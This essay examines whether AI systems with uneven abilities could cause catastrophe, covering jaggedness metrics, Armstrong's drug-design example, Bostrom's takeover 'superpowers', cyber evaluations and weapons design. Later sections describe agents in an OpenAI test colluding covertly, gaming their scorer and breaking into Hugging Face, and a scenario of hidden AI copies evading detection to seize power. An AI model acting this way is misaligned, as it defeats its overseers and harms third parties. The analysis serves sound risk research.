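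Some researchers call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not seen in people, and they expect this to last because computers and brains work so differently. A silly mistake is therefore weak evidence of a system's overall ability. For example, changes to a photograph that people cannot see can make an image-sorting program give it an absurd label. The program still sorts most photographs correctly, and some research suggests it is responding consistently to details that people miss. Similarly, a good score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with high scores in people.

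If they are right, "a little general intelligence" is not a single quantity. The definition of a lopsided system used here has the same weakness, because it counts fields, and the count depends on who draws up the list. For example, a list that divided mathematics into twenty fields and treated managing people as one could make GPT-5 look very well rounded.

### A measure of unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way of putting a number on unevenness, which they and many others call jaggedness. For each task they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. They cut off extreme results at 3 standard deviations above or below the human average, and call the result z. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values across N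 tasks, where z̄ is their average:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i-\bar z\right)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one equally far below them. The highest possible value is 3.

The worked example compares two of Google's models on two tasks. On a mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. These two z-scores give it an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which give it a lower index of 0.91.

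Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to support a broader conclusion. The limit on the mathematics score can also explain the fall in the index. The contest has a maximum of 15 points, so even a perfect score would give a z of only 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve at mathematics and plenty at the puzzles, which made the gap almost bound to shrink.

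The index would also be badly misleading for a chess program. If a program scored +3 in one of ten tasks and −3 in the other nine, its index would be 1.8. If it scored +3 in only one of a hundred tasks and −3 in the rest, its index would fall to 0.6, making it appear smoother than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system at +3 in half its tasks and −3 in the other half gets the maximum. The index therefore suits broad systems with large gaps, but not a system that is very weak at everything except one task.

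### One factor behind the scores

Statistical work on AI test results seems to count against Armstrong's view. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, much as people do. Epoch AI compared 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests from different categories.

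Several studies have looked for a general factor in AI models like the human g. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found one that accounts for about 66% of the differences in scores among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten tests. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), found 90% for 19 models and five tests, whereas the first factor usually explains 40–60% of the differences among people. An earlier analysis described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling.

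Coding follows the same pattern, though one might have expected a computer program to become a brilliant programmer long before it could write a decent essay. In Krakauer's data, coding scores rose along with scores in general knowledge, school mathematics, harder mathematics and science, and the coding test tracks the general factor about as closely as the other four tests do.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because the models come from different years. Among children aged 5 to 15, scores in arithmetic, spelling and running would also correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. Epoch AI gives the same warning about tests that span long periods. Krakauer adds that the models learn from much the same text and that companies train with the well-known tests in mind.

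He also grouped the models by release date, using four tests. The main factor explained 92% of the differences among 8 models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next 7, and 64% among 4 models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. In the last group, a second factor seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from broad recall. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. But we would expect this pattern if developers had begun to focus on improving particular skills.

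Even if AI models' scores on different tests were perfectly correlated, a model could still be strong in one field and weak in another compared with people. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on a mathematics test and 5, 7 and 9 on a memory test, and people average 60 on both. The correlation between the tests is 1, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models' scores. But the best model is far above people at mathematics and far below them at memory. The factor describes how models differ from each other, while Armstrong's claim is about how one model's abilities compare with people's.

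The samples also leave out the systems that best fit his claim. Epoch AI included only models with scores on at least eight tests, and AlphaGo would have none. The correlations come from systems that companies built to handle many kinds of tasks.

Still, something produces the general factor, and Epoch AI's post describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Armstrong's separation would be easy in the contingent world and difficult in the deep one.

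Epoch AI's own analysis covers a wider range of tests, including some where the model operates a computer or watches videos, and its main factor accounts for only about half the differences in scores. The analysis also finds a smaller factor, on the edge of statistical significance. Models that score high on this factor are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest are all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI calls the factor "Claudiness". It takes the factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Many of the scores were missing and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which makes the borderline result even less certain.

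Companies' spending is a better sign. They are buying specialised training material for one industry after another, which would be odd if skill spread freely between fields. Epoch AI notes that skills from this training might spread widely anyway, so this doesn't settle the matter. Skill probably spreads enough to give any language model some breadth, but not enough to make it equally good at everything.

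Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them, have more general ability, but with diminishing returns. Each further gain in general ability therefore takes more added parameters than the last, which gives a developer whose AI already has one great skill a reason to stop adding breadth early. The finding is about how many parameters general ability takes, not how useful it is, so it doesn't confirm the claim that Armstrong qualified with "possibly".

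### How long the gaps last

Toner gives several reasons to expect unevenness to continue. Developers can now train a model intensively on any task where a computer can check the answer, so models have improved especially fast at mathematics and coding. A business strategy or a summer plan for three children is much harder to check. The context needed for some work, such as software, is already written down, but a colleague of hers who manages grants has to know which documents are out of date and whom to phone for an exception. Models also struggle in hostile settings because people can still trick them. They are worse at physical work than mental work, and many jobs that seem mental depend on having handled the equipment or met the people.

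These reasons suggest which abilities will be strongest. A program can often check whether a break-in succeeded, so an AI could become far better at computer intrusion than at other tasks. Persuading a committee or running a secret organisation for a year gives slower and more ambiguous feedback. An attacker with such uneven abilities would also face people trying to trick it, which is one of the conditions under which Toner expects AI to be weak.

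She accepts that AI may eventually become better than people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive before then. She disputes only that its abilities will even out soon. Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", expects gaps to close in sudden jumps. In *The Shape of AI*, a post on his blog One Useful Thing, he writes that a system is "only as functional as its worst components". One AI system reproduced and updated twelve large medical reviews in two days, work that would take people about twelve years, but it could not email researchers for unpublished data, so a person had to finish the job. Once a company sees that one weakness is holding back a lot of work, it has good reason to concentrate on fixing it.

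The fastest recent example of an AI weakness shrinking is on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules and aim the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached about 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

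GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% that day in a different setup, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. Part of the remaining weakness may therefore lie in how the model handles its memory during a long task, which better software around the model can help with. But the 62.7% score is the one comparable to the earlier scores.

The same model scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems written to stump mathematicians, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Its abilities are certainly uneven, since it scored well below 100% on puzzles that people can solve. But it is hardly weak, and it shows how quickly a large gap can become a modest one.

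The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores fits both of Epoch AI's worlds. Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles, as one would expect on the contingent view. Or general ability may have risen gradually until it reached the level the puzzles require, which would produce a steep rise like the one in the chain of steps. The leading models in March did well on many other tests and still scored almost nothing on this one, so an AI can evidently be strong on many tests and fail almost completely on something new. At the recent pace, though, it might not stay at that stage for a year.

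### Whether there is such a thing as a little

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on LessWrong, argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, so it can't have a modest amount. On his view, nobody could build an AI that was a genius at engineering but not at scheming, because the two skills are in a sense the same.

Ruthenis thinks human understanding is universal, in a way similar to Turing-completeness and probability theory. A set of rules for handling data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Rules that fall slightly short can never do some computations, however long they run. In probability theory, a few simple requirements on sensible reasoning lead to a single set of axioms. Ruthenis thinks people can form a concept of almost anything and then compress it, so that a mass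 of traders becomes a market and a long run of chess moves becomes a strategy. He adds that any mind needs this ability to get by, because the world is too big to fit inside it.

The analogy with Turing-completeness supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. Two Turing-complete machines can differ a billionfold in speed and memory, and the slower one might take centuries to do a job that the other does in seconds. Only the faster one would be a cause for concern, though both are universal. Even if universality is all-or-nothing, how much a system can achieve in a month can vary by degree. Universality could also appear when something that had been growing gradually passed a threshold, without a sudden jump in what the system could do.

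Ruthenis concedes much of this. He says a system might have the core of general intelligence but give it little computing power, use it rarely or let old habits override it. Such a system seems very similar to Armstrong's AI with a bare minimum of general intelligence. But Ruthenis thinks this stage would be short and easy to miss. He thinks today's models already have far more computing power than general intelligence needs, so the first one to acquire the core might go from weak to superhuman within a few training steps.

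Language models create a problem for his view, because he has strong theoretical reasons to deny that they have general intelligence. He suggests that they have a huge stock of ready-made methods, from solving an equation to "do philosophy", with blanks that the model fills in from the question. If a sum uses a made-up variable name, the model puts that name into a method it already has. Ilić and Gignac's interpretation is compatible with this, since they thought the general factor in AI scores reflected acquired knowledge more than fresh reasoning. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is also consistent with his suggestion.

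But if Ruthenis is right about language models, a system can write software, plan a project and run a shop, though badly, without any general intelligence in his sense. Armstrong's argument needs only that kind of competence. Whether a system has the core or a very large stock of methods makes little difference to the target of a plan that works. The difference would matter in a situation unlike anything in the training data. The scores on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar situations, weaken the claim that models can adapt only in known ways, unless their developers trained them on puzzles of the same type. Ruthenis admits that a system's behaviour may not reveal which kind it is, which makes his view hard to test.

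### The specialist and the uneven generalist

An AI with lopsided abilities could be either a specialist or an uneven generalist. A specialist, such as a Go program or a protein model, learned from one kind of data and can do almost nothing outside its field. An uneven generalist, such as GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra, learned from a large part of what people have written, has some ability in nearly every field, and is exceptional in a few.

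Armstrong's third claim, that an AI can be far above people in one field and at or below them in most others, is plainly true of specialists and true for a while of generalists. GPT-5 still fell short of a well-educated adult in eight of the ten abilities in the table, but the total score had doubled in about two years. As its gaps close, an uneven generalist becomes the general AI that people on LessWrong worried about from the start, and its strongest abilities may improve in the meantime.

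Specialist and generalist systems also come to combine breadth with great skill in opposite orders. A specialist has the skill first and gains some breadth only when someone connects it to another system or works with it personally. A generalist has the breadth first, and its developers add the skill by training it hard in one field, as Anthropic did with coding. The generalist's route looks easier, since a company can start from a model it already sells. The system Armstrong described in 2014 is therefore more likely to be a chatbot with one extraordinary skill than a chess program that has learned to plan.

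Specialists and generalists also need different checks. Anyone who knows what a specialist was trained on can roughly predict what it will be unable to do. A generalist's weaknesses need regular retesting, since one score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

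## Which lopsided systems would be dangerous acting on their own

Armstrong's drug-designing program is about as specialised as a dangerous system could be. It has a huge amount of research on human biology and the spread of disease, and its assigned goal is to reduce human mortality in 50 years' time.

The goal was meant to help people live longer, but if the program counts deaths in the fiftieth year, it can also lower the count by leaving fewer people alive to die. Suppose the world would otherwise have 10 billion people that year and 1% of them would die, which is 100 million deaths. Drugs that halved everyone's risk would reduce this to 50 million. If nine-tenths of those people had already died or had never been born, there would be 10 million deaths, even though no one's health had improved. A program that ranks drugs by this number would rank a drug that caused this population loss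 above one that halved everyone's risk.

The program also has to get its drugs past the regulator. Armstrong supposed that its makers would turn this into a requirement that a drug cause no deaths and some improvement in health over the first few years. A drug that helps at first and causes sterility or death later would meet the requirement. The program could design one without intending to deceive the regulator, or even knowing what a regulator is. It looks for the best-scoring design that meets the requirement, which doesn't cover later years. Armstrong thought such a drug would be trivial for it to design. The example depends on this claim, but he gave no chemical reason for it.

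### Objections to the drug-designing program

One reader pointed out that statisticians define mortality as deaths divided by population, so a smaller population wouldn't improve the score. Armstrong replied that the program could also prevent births, or kill everyone before the 50 years were up. Neither reply quite works for a rate. Without births, the population would be older in the fiftieth year and its death rate higher. With nobody left, the rate would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined and would count as success only through a programming error. But if the score depends on the death rate in one particular year, the program can still improve it by killing the people most likely to die that year the year before. The same reader noted that a drug that killed heart patients in some other way would serve a goal of reducing deaths from heart disease.

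Others doubted that anyone would set the goal, since a sensible company would ask about the risk to people already alive, or ask for something much smaller, such as a protein that binds to a given molecule. This is a good objection to the example as a prediction, but it may weaken as the programs improve. Choosing which molecule to target is a hard part of designing medicines, so the owner of a superhuman design program would be tempted to let it choose the target and ask only for healthier patients.

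Another reader thought that a narrow program could not have the concept of mortality, since doctors know that the line between alive and dead is blurred. Armstrong answered that a drug-designing program could manage with "the heart stopped" or "the heart didn't stop", because drug design offers few ways to exploit such a crude definition. The same reader imagined telling a computer to remove the mercury from Ohio's streams and change nothing else, which is impossible because any method changes something upstream. If the user then allows changes to anything unimportant, the computer has to know what people consider important. That example mostly supports Armstrong, because a program needs very little understanding to pursue a crude goal and much more to pursue a safe version of it.

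A commenter on *Another type of intelligence explosion* argued that the program was dangerous only because its goal concerned the real population, and that reasoning about a drug's effects on real populations is a general skill. I doubt that this reasoning has to be general. Simple epidemic models use a few numbers, such as population size and how often people meet. Another participant thought that a specialised AI could predict human behaviour from statistics without modelling anyone's mind. The program only needs a model good enough to rank drugs, because factories make them, doctors prescribe them and patients take them.

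The most practical objection was that a program with no understanding of people can't lie to them. Its operators could ask for a full account of its plan and, if the plan ended in disaster, change the goal and try again. Someone asked how a program that doesn't model minds would understand a request for a full account. Armstrong added that any account simple enough for people to follow leaves things out. If people keep rejecting plans whose accounts reveal a disaster, they may end up choosing a bad plan whose account happens to hide it.

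Suppose 80 of the program's best 100 designs are harmful, and its summaries leave out the harm one time in ten. Operators who reject every alarming summary would still accept 8 harmful designs along with the 20 safe ones, so more than a quarter of the designs they accept would be harmful. They can do much better by asking direct questions, as one reader suggested, since questions about how many or how likely have short answers. The program must predict how many people will be alive in 50 years to calculate its score, so anyone who asked for that number would discover the problem.

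The example still shows that a system with almost no general ability could contribute to an enormous catastrophe if people carelessly manufactured and swallowed what it designed without understanding it. But they would have many chances to stop, and the program could do nothing to prevent that. Armstrong agreed that the program would be more threatening if it could plan for human countermeasures.

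It is also an odd example of his claim about a *little* breadth, because the program has almost none and people supply what it lacks. With some breadth of its own, the program might anticipate its operators' likely questions and choose a design that would survive them.

### Catastrophe, power and survival without people

Another commenter on the same post took the opposite view to Armstrong's, arguing that narrow AIs might hurt people the way a bulldozer with a brick on its accelerator would, but that this would be "a screwup, not a species ending event". The commenter thought an AI with no concept of minds or of its own existence would be about as threatening as a robot vacuum cleaner that empties its bag so it can collect the same dust again. On this view, a general AI is dangerous because it understands enough to stop people from changing its goals.

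Part of this disagreement is about which outcome to worry about. There are at least three:

- **Causing a catastrophe** means killing a very large number of people or destroying what they depend on. A system has to do this only once.
- **Holding power** means continuing to get its way while people try to stop it.
- **Surviving without people** means keeping its computers powered and repaired when nobody else will.

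The bulldozer comparison is convincing on whether a system could hold power, because a system that can't recognise opposition can't respond to it. It is less convincing on whether a system could cause a catastrophe, because a bulldozer damages only what is in front of it, while a drug or a piece of software can be in millions of places at once.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger similarly argue that a computer virus containing some narrow AI could threaten a global catastrophe, which they define as human extinction or the end of civilisation. This could happen if vulnerable machines were spread across the world, or if a few of the affected machines had global reach, as nuclear weapon controls do. They also classify the dangers by how powerful the AI is and whose decisions lead to the disaster. The dangers they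 list for today's narrow AI include accidents, terrorism and people taking risks to gain an advantage, but they list none at that level from AI whose goals conflict with ours.

General ability can also make a catastrophe less likely. An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive, if it understands this and its goal requires it to keep running. The drug-designing program would not take this dependence into account. There may be a range between complete ignorance and the ability to survive alone in which a somewhat broader system is more careful.

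Matching people at everything is therefore the wrong test of whether an AI is dangerous. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has argued that an AI's weakness is reassuring only if the missing ability is necessary for the harm. The first chess programs to beat the best players probably had a worse feel for the game than grandmasters, but won because they could search many more moves. The writer also points out that some Go programs beat the best humans despite a weakness that players of moderate strength could exploit once they knew about it.

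The Go example also shows why holding power is harder than winning once. A system with a large blind spot may still win a single contest, but if it stays in charge, its opponents have time to find the blind spot and exploit it repeatedly. One participant in the thread *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagined an AI that was superb at making paperclips but ordinary at mining and research, and thought that people could corner and destroy it before it learned to do without them. Several such systems with different weaknesses would be harder to stop.

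### Bostrom's six superpowers

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists six abilities, which Bostrom calls "superpowers," that an AI might use to take control of the world. Armstrong thought that some of these could be enough to cause devastation even if an AI never developed others.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
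| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over |

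Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could beat any single team of security experts would be far above the best people in that field, and so could be a lopsided system, but it might still lose to all the world's defenders working together.

Strategising differs from the others because it is largely the ability to weigh and combine results from several fields, which is part of what this report calls general ability. An AI with superhuman strategy and no other strengths would therefore not be narrow in the sense that matters here, though it would be poor at carrying out its plans.

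Bostrom also thinks that an agent strong in only a few narrow areas could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But he is describing a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about risks to its own survival, internally coordinated and without opponents. Patience and care require a good deal of breadth, and an agent without opponents does not have to defend its power.

How dangerous a narrow AI would be depends heavily on whether people can oppose it, as the example of trading shows. One member of the reading group worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it collected trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the electronic markets before letting one trader become so dominant, and that people would go back to signing paper on a trading floor. A third was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would know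 how to deal with the physical world.

I find the second reply fairly persuasive. This kind of wealth is made up of claims that other people agree to honour, and they can stop honouring them. The trading program could still do serious damage, for example by wrecking pension funds before anyone closed the market. But to keep the money, it would have to foresee when its own success would make people change the rules, and it couldn't reliably learn that from the history of share prices.

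### Manipulation

Manipulation is the skill most likely to make up for missing abilities, because a persuasive enough system can get others to do what it can't. A commenter compared Armstrong's (100, 5, 5) specialist, which is strong only in social skills, to Hitler, describing it as very good at manipulating people and taking power but stupid about what to do afterwards.

Such a ruler could appoint engineers instead of understanding engineering itself, but it would need to know when they were wrong or telling it what it wanted to hear. That takes some knowledge, though much less than doing the work, as Columbus's dealings with his shipwrights suggest. A ruler at 5 might choose the most confident adviser every time. It might also start a war it had no chance of winning, which would be a disaster for everyone else too. An AI that uses power badly could therefore cause a catastrophe through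 the same weakness that later makes it lose that power.

There is some evidence that AI is now superhuman at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests, because people who give to charity may be glad they did.

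Neither its persuasive skill nor its breadth kept the AI from doing well in this study, but a donation is a small, well-defined request. Building a following takes a long series of requests to different people, some of whom will talk to each other. A manipulator would have to keep its promises consistent, notice when a supporter had become a rival, and know which officials could do what it asked. The study supports the claim that the first conversation could go well, but how much general ability the thousandth would need is still a guess.

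Persuasion may also be hard to separate from other abilities. Knowing about harbours, for example, makes it easier to persuade a harbour master. An AI that learned persuasion from human text would probably have learned a great deal else, although an AI could be extremely charming and know very little. The persuasion specialist at (100, 5, 5) may therefore be one of the less likely lopsided systems.

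### Computer intrusion

Computer intrusion offers the best direct evidence, because testers can build a network and see how far an AI gets. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Some tests were separate puzzles that required the model to find and exploit a weakness in a system. No model had completed any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

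AISI also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack.

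The models differed mainly in how well they handled long sequences of steps. UC Today, a trade publication, noted that Mythos Preview was roughly level with other leading models on many of the separate puzzles but stood out on the long sequence. That looks like a modest difference in reliability adding up over many steps, as in the chain model, perhaps along with a better ability to keep track of what it had already found. Both also help with long tasks in other fields, so the weaker models were partly limited by a kind of general ability, though all the tasks here were computer work.

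Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but this is little evidence that it lacked breadth. AISI reported that the model got stuck on the ordinary computer network, where the limit was its narrow skill, so the attempt gave little evidence of how it would have handled the industrial part. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

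With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference between three successes and six. If the difference is real, it needn't reflect a large change in the AI. Under the simple chain model, reliability at each step would need to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

These results concern weakly defended networks. In the simulations, no defenders responded to the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's staff also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. It didn't have to choose a victim, get in from outside, or decide what to do with a network it controlled. A large-scale attacker would have to make such decisions repeatedly, and an AI with little breadth should struggle with them.

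### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to attack it. These agents were language models that work through tasks on their own, using a computer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days and received more than a thousand transcripts.

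OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they assumed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

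These agents were uneven generalists with a lot of general ability. One gave hundreds of assignments to others, who passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed conventions for who was responsible for what and when to stop. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. The investigators judged that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone the milestones these agents reached together.

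The agents were mostly copies of a few models, which shared a language and a way of working, so their success doesn't settle Armstrong's doubt about connecting very different specialists. It does show that many similar agents can supply breadth by dividing up the work, though they weren't especially good at this and sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

The incident also makes the simulated attacks look less artificial, since Hugging Face is a real company with real servers. The agents had some luck, though, because one of them found working login details exposed on the internet.

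The agents were skilled enough to break in, but their judgement about why they should was much worse. Hundreds of them spent days on an elaborate attack to learn about a check they were trying to defeat, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the scorer did not make that check. The agents resemble the ruler who is excellent at taking power but poor at knowing what to use it for, though a person in their position might have made the same mistake, since they could not directly see how the scorer worked.

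The attack slowed sharply from 12 July because many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and because it had produced nothing useful about the scorer. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers and ran under time limits that OpenAI had set. They caused a serious breach but never came close to holding power or surviving without people.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she gave her personal view that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected leading agents to be able within six months to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could then bring in newer models and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, and governments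 and armies came to depend on the same systems, the group might seize real power.

"More than halfway" is a feeling rather than a measurement, and a commenter doubted that most routes to a takeover, including nanotechnology, robot armies and an industrial base independent of people, would be available within six months. But Cotra's route doesn't require the AIs to survive without people until late in the process, if at all, because people would keep supplying the computers and handing over the work. Its early stages depend more on patience, secrecy and an understanding of what managers will notice. Cotra pointed out that these agents had made little effort to hide from people, because they were trying to fool a scorer. The incident didn't test whether they had the breadth to keep a secret from a suspicious company for a year.

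### Weapons design

A superhuman weapons designer would have the most destructive skill of these systems but the least ability to use it alone. Someone would still have to obtain the materials, build the weapon, find out why it doesn't work and build it again. A sceptic in another LessWrong discussion was confident that no AI could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity without a large amount of new data and experiments, because noise in the existing data limits what any program can extract from it. He may be too confident, since a better program can sometimes get much more out of old data, as the protein-folding programs did. But his point about experiments is a good one, and a narrow designer could not run them.

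In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed to narrow successes in chess, Go and protein folding. He expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while it was still far from fully general. Yudkowsky could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, before the world ended. But he did not believe that an AI able to design tiny machines for factories made of proteins to build would come before then. He considered these "different orders of problem", and thought it no coincidence that only the second could change the world's future.

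He did not explain the difference there, but it may be that designing a molecular machine takes knowledge of several fields and some judgement about how they fit together. A proof is finished when every step follows from the ones before, and a computer can check it. A molecular machine has to work in a warm, crowded liquid where its parts bump into everything else. Its designer must predict how it will behave there, work out how to manufacture the parts, and guess which predictions are likely to be wrong.

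FrontierMath results show that AI has since become very strong at mathematics, and nothing like a takeover has followed. That fits both Yudkowsky's claim about theorems and Ngo's view, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Protein folding is a better test because it is a hard problem about the physical world that a narrow program largely solved. But that program had a large collection of natural proteins whose shapes people had already measured, an advantage that a designer of new machines would lack.

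If Yudkowsky is right, a lopsided system would not produce the designs that could do the most harm, because they need too much general ability. Ngo's view implies that a system could be superhuman at this kind of design while remaining weak at politics, business and much else. His view is more worrying for Armstrong's argument, because self-replicating molecular machines might allow an AI to survive without people. An AI with any other skill on Bostrom's list would still depend on human industry for a long time.

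Computer chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and each of its most advanced machines has more than 100,000 parts. In another part of the same debate, Carl Shulman guessed that if aliens carried off ASML and its suppliers, humanity would fail to replace them within two years but manage it within ten. Yudkowsky thought this sounded reasonable. An AI that had got rid of people could run on existing chips for a while, but it would then have to rebuild that industry, and the mines and power stations behind it, with whatever robots it had. An AI weak in most fields could not do this unless its one great skill replaced the whole supply chain.

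Yudkowsky also thinks that an AI that only produces plans and one that carries them out differ little in intelligence, since anyone can connect the planner's output to a motor. The pharmaceutical industry carried out the drug-designing program's plans, thinking it was making medicine. An AI that designed an obvious weapon would have to find someone willing to build it.

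## A narrow tool in a person's hands

A commenter in the 2014 thread wrote that a tool AI that designs weapons or viruses is dangerous only in the wrong hands, but that it will reach the wrong hands eventually. Another participant had drawn the same worry from Armstrong's conclusion, since the person using a narrow tool supplies the general ability it lacks.

This argument explicitly assumes that the person can do what the tool can't (state the goal, interpret the output and carry out the remaining steps) and that the tool will at some point reach someone who means harm. It also depends on a premise that nobody in the thread stated, that the tool supplies something the person lacked. For example, an excellent lock-picking machine adds little for a burglar who was already going to break the window.

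In the chain model, how much a narrow tool helps depends on the user. Suppose a harmful project needs a good design, and someone has a 50% chance of finding one without the tool and a 95% chance with it. If that person has a 6% chance of completing all the other steps, the tool raises the chance of success from 3% to about 6%. If the person has an 80% chance of completing them, the tool raises it from 40% to 76%. A narrow tool therefore adds most for people who are already likely to complete the other steps. But there are many more unskilled people than skilled ones, so small gains for each of them could still add up.

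### The toxic-molecule exercise

The best-known test of the argument began when the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and his colleague Fabio Urbina published the results in 2022 with two arms-control specialists, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The company had a model that proposed new medicines and normally marked down molecules it predicted to be poisonous. The researchers made it favour them instead. The paper reports that in less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The model predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than any publicly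 known agent.

People supplied all the general ability. They thought of the question, changed what the model rewarded, and recognised VX by comparing structures with public databases. They were specialists with decades of experience in this kind of work, and they wrote that misuse had never occurred to them before the invitation. Once someone had suggested a harmful goal, they needed very little effort to set it.

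The exercise provides much less evidence about the remaining steps, because nobody made any of the molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports the researchers' warning that many companies synthesise chemicals to order and that few checks would stop them from making a new toxic agent. Urbina told Chemistry World that some of the predictions were bound to be false positives.

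von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that almost anyone in the field could reverse such a model, but thought the chance of an AI-designed chemical weapon ever posing a real threat was very low. Such models look only at how a molecule's structure relates to its effects. They can't reliably predict whether anyone could make it at a reasonable cost, and plenty of promising drugs have failed for that reason. A weapon also has to meet many requirements besides toxicity. His strongest point concerns the unstated premise. Existing chemical weapons are quite lethal enough, so a new molecule doesn't supply what an attacker lacks.

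That is a good objection to treating the exercise as evidence of a new danger from chemical weapons, but it wouldn't apply in a field where existing weapons were poor and better design would make a large difference. Von Csefalvay also allowed that an attacker would be interested in a molecule that escaped the usual methods of detection or didn't require any controlled ingredients, though he thought the models of 2022 gave no help with that.

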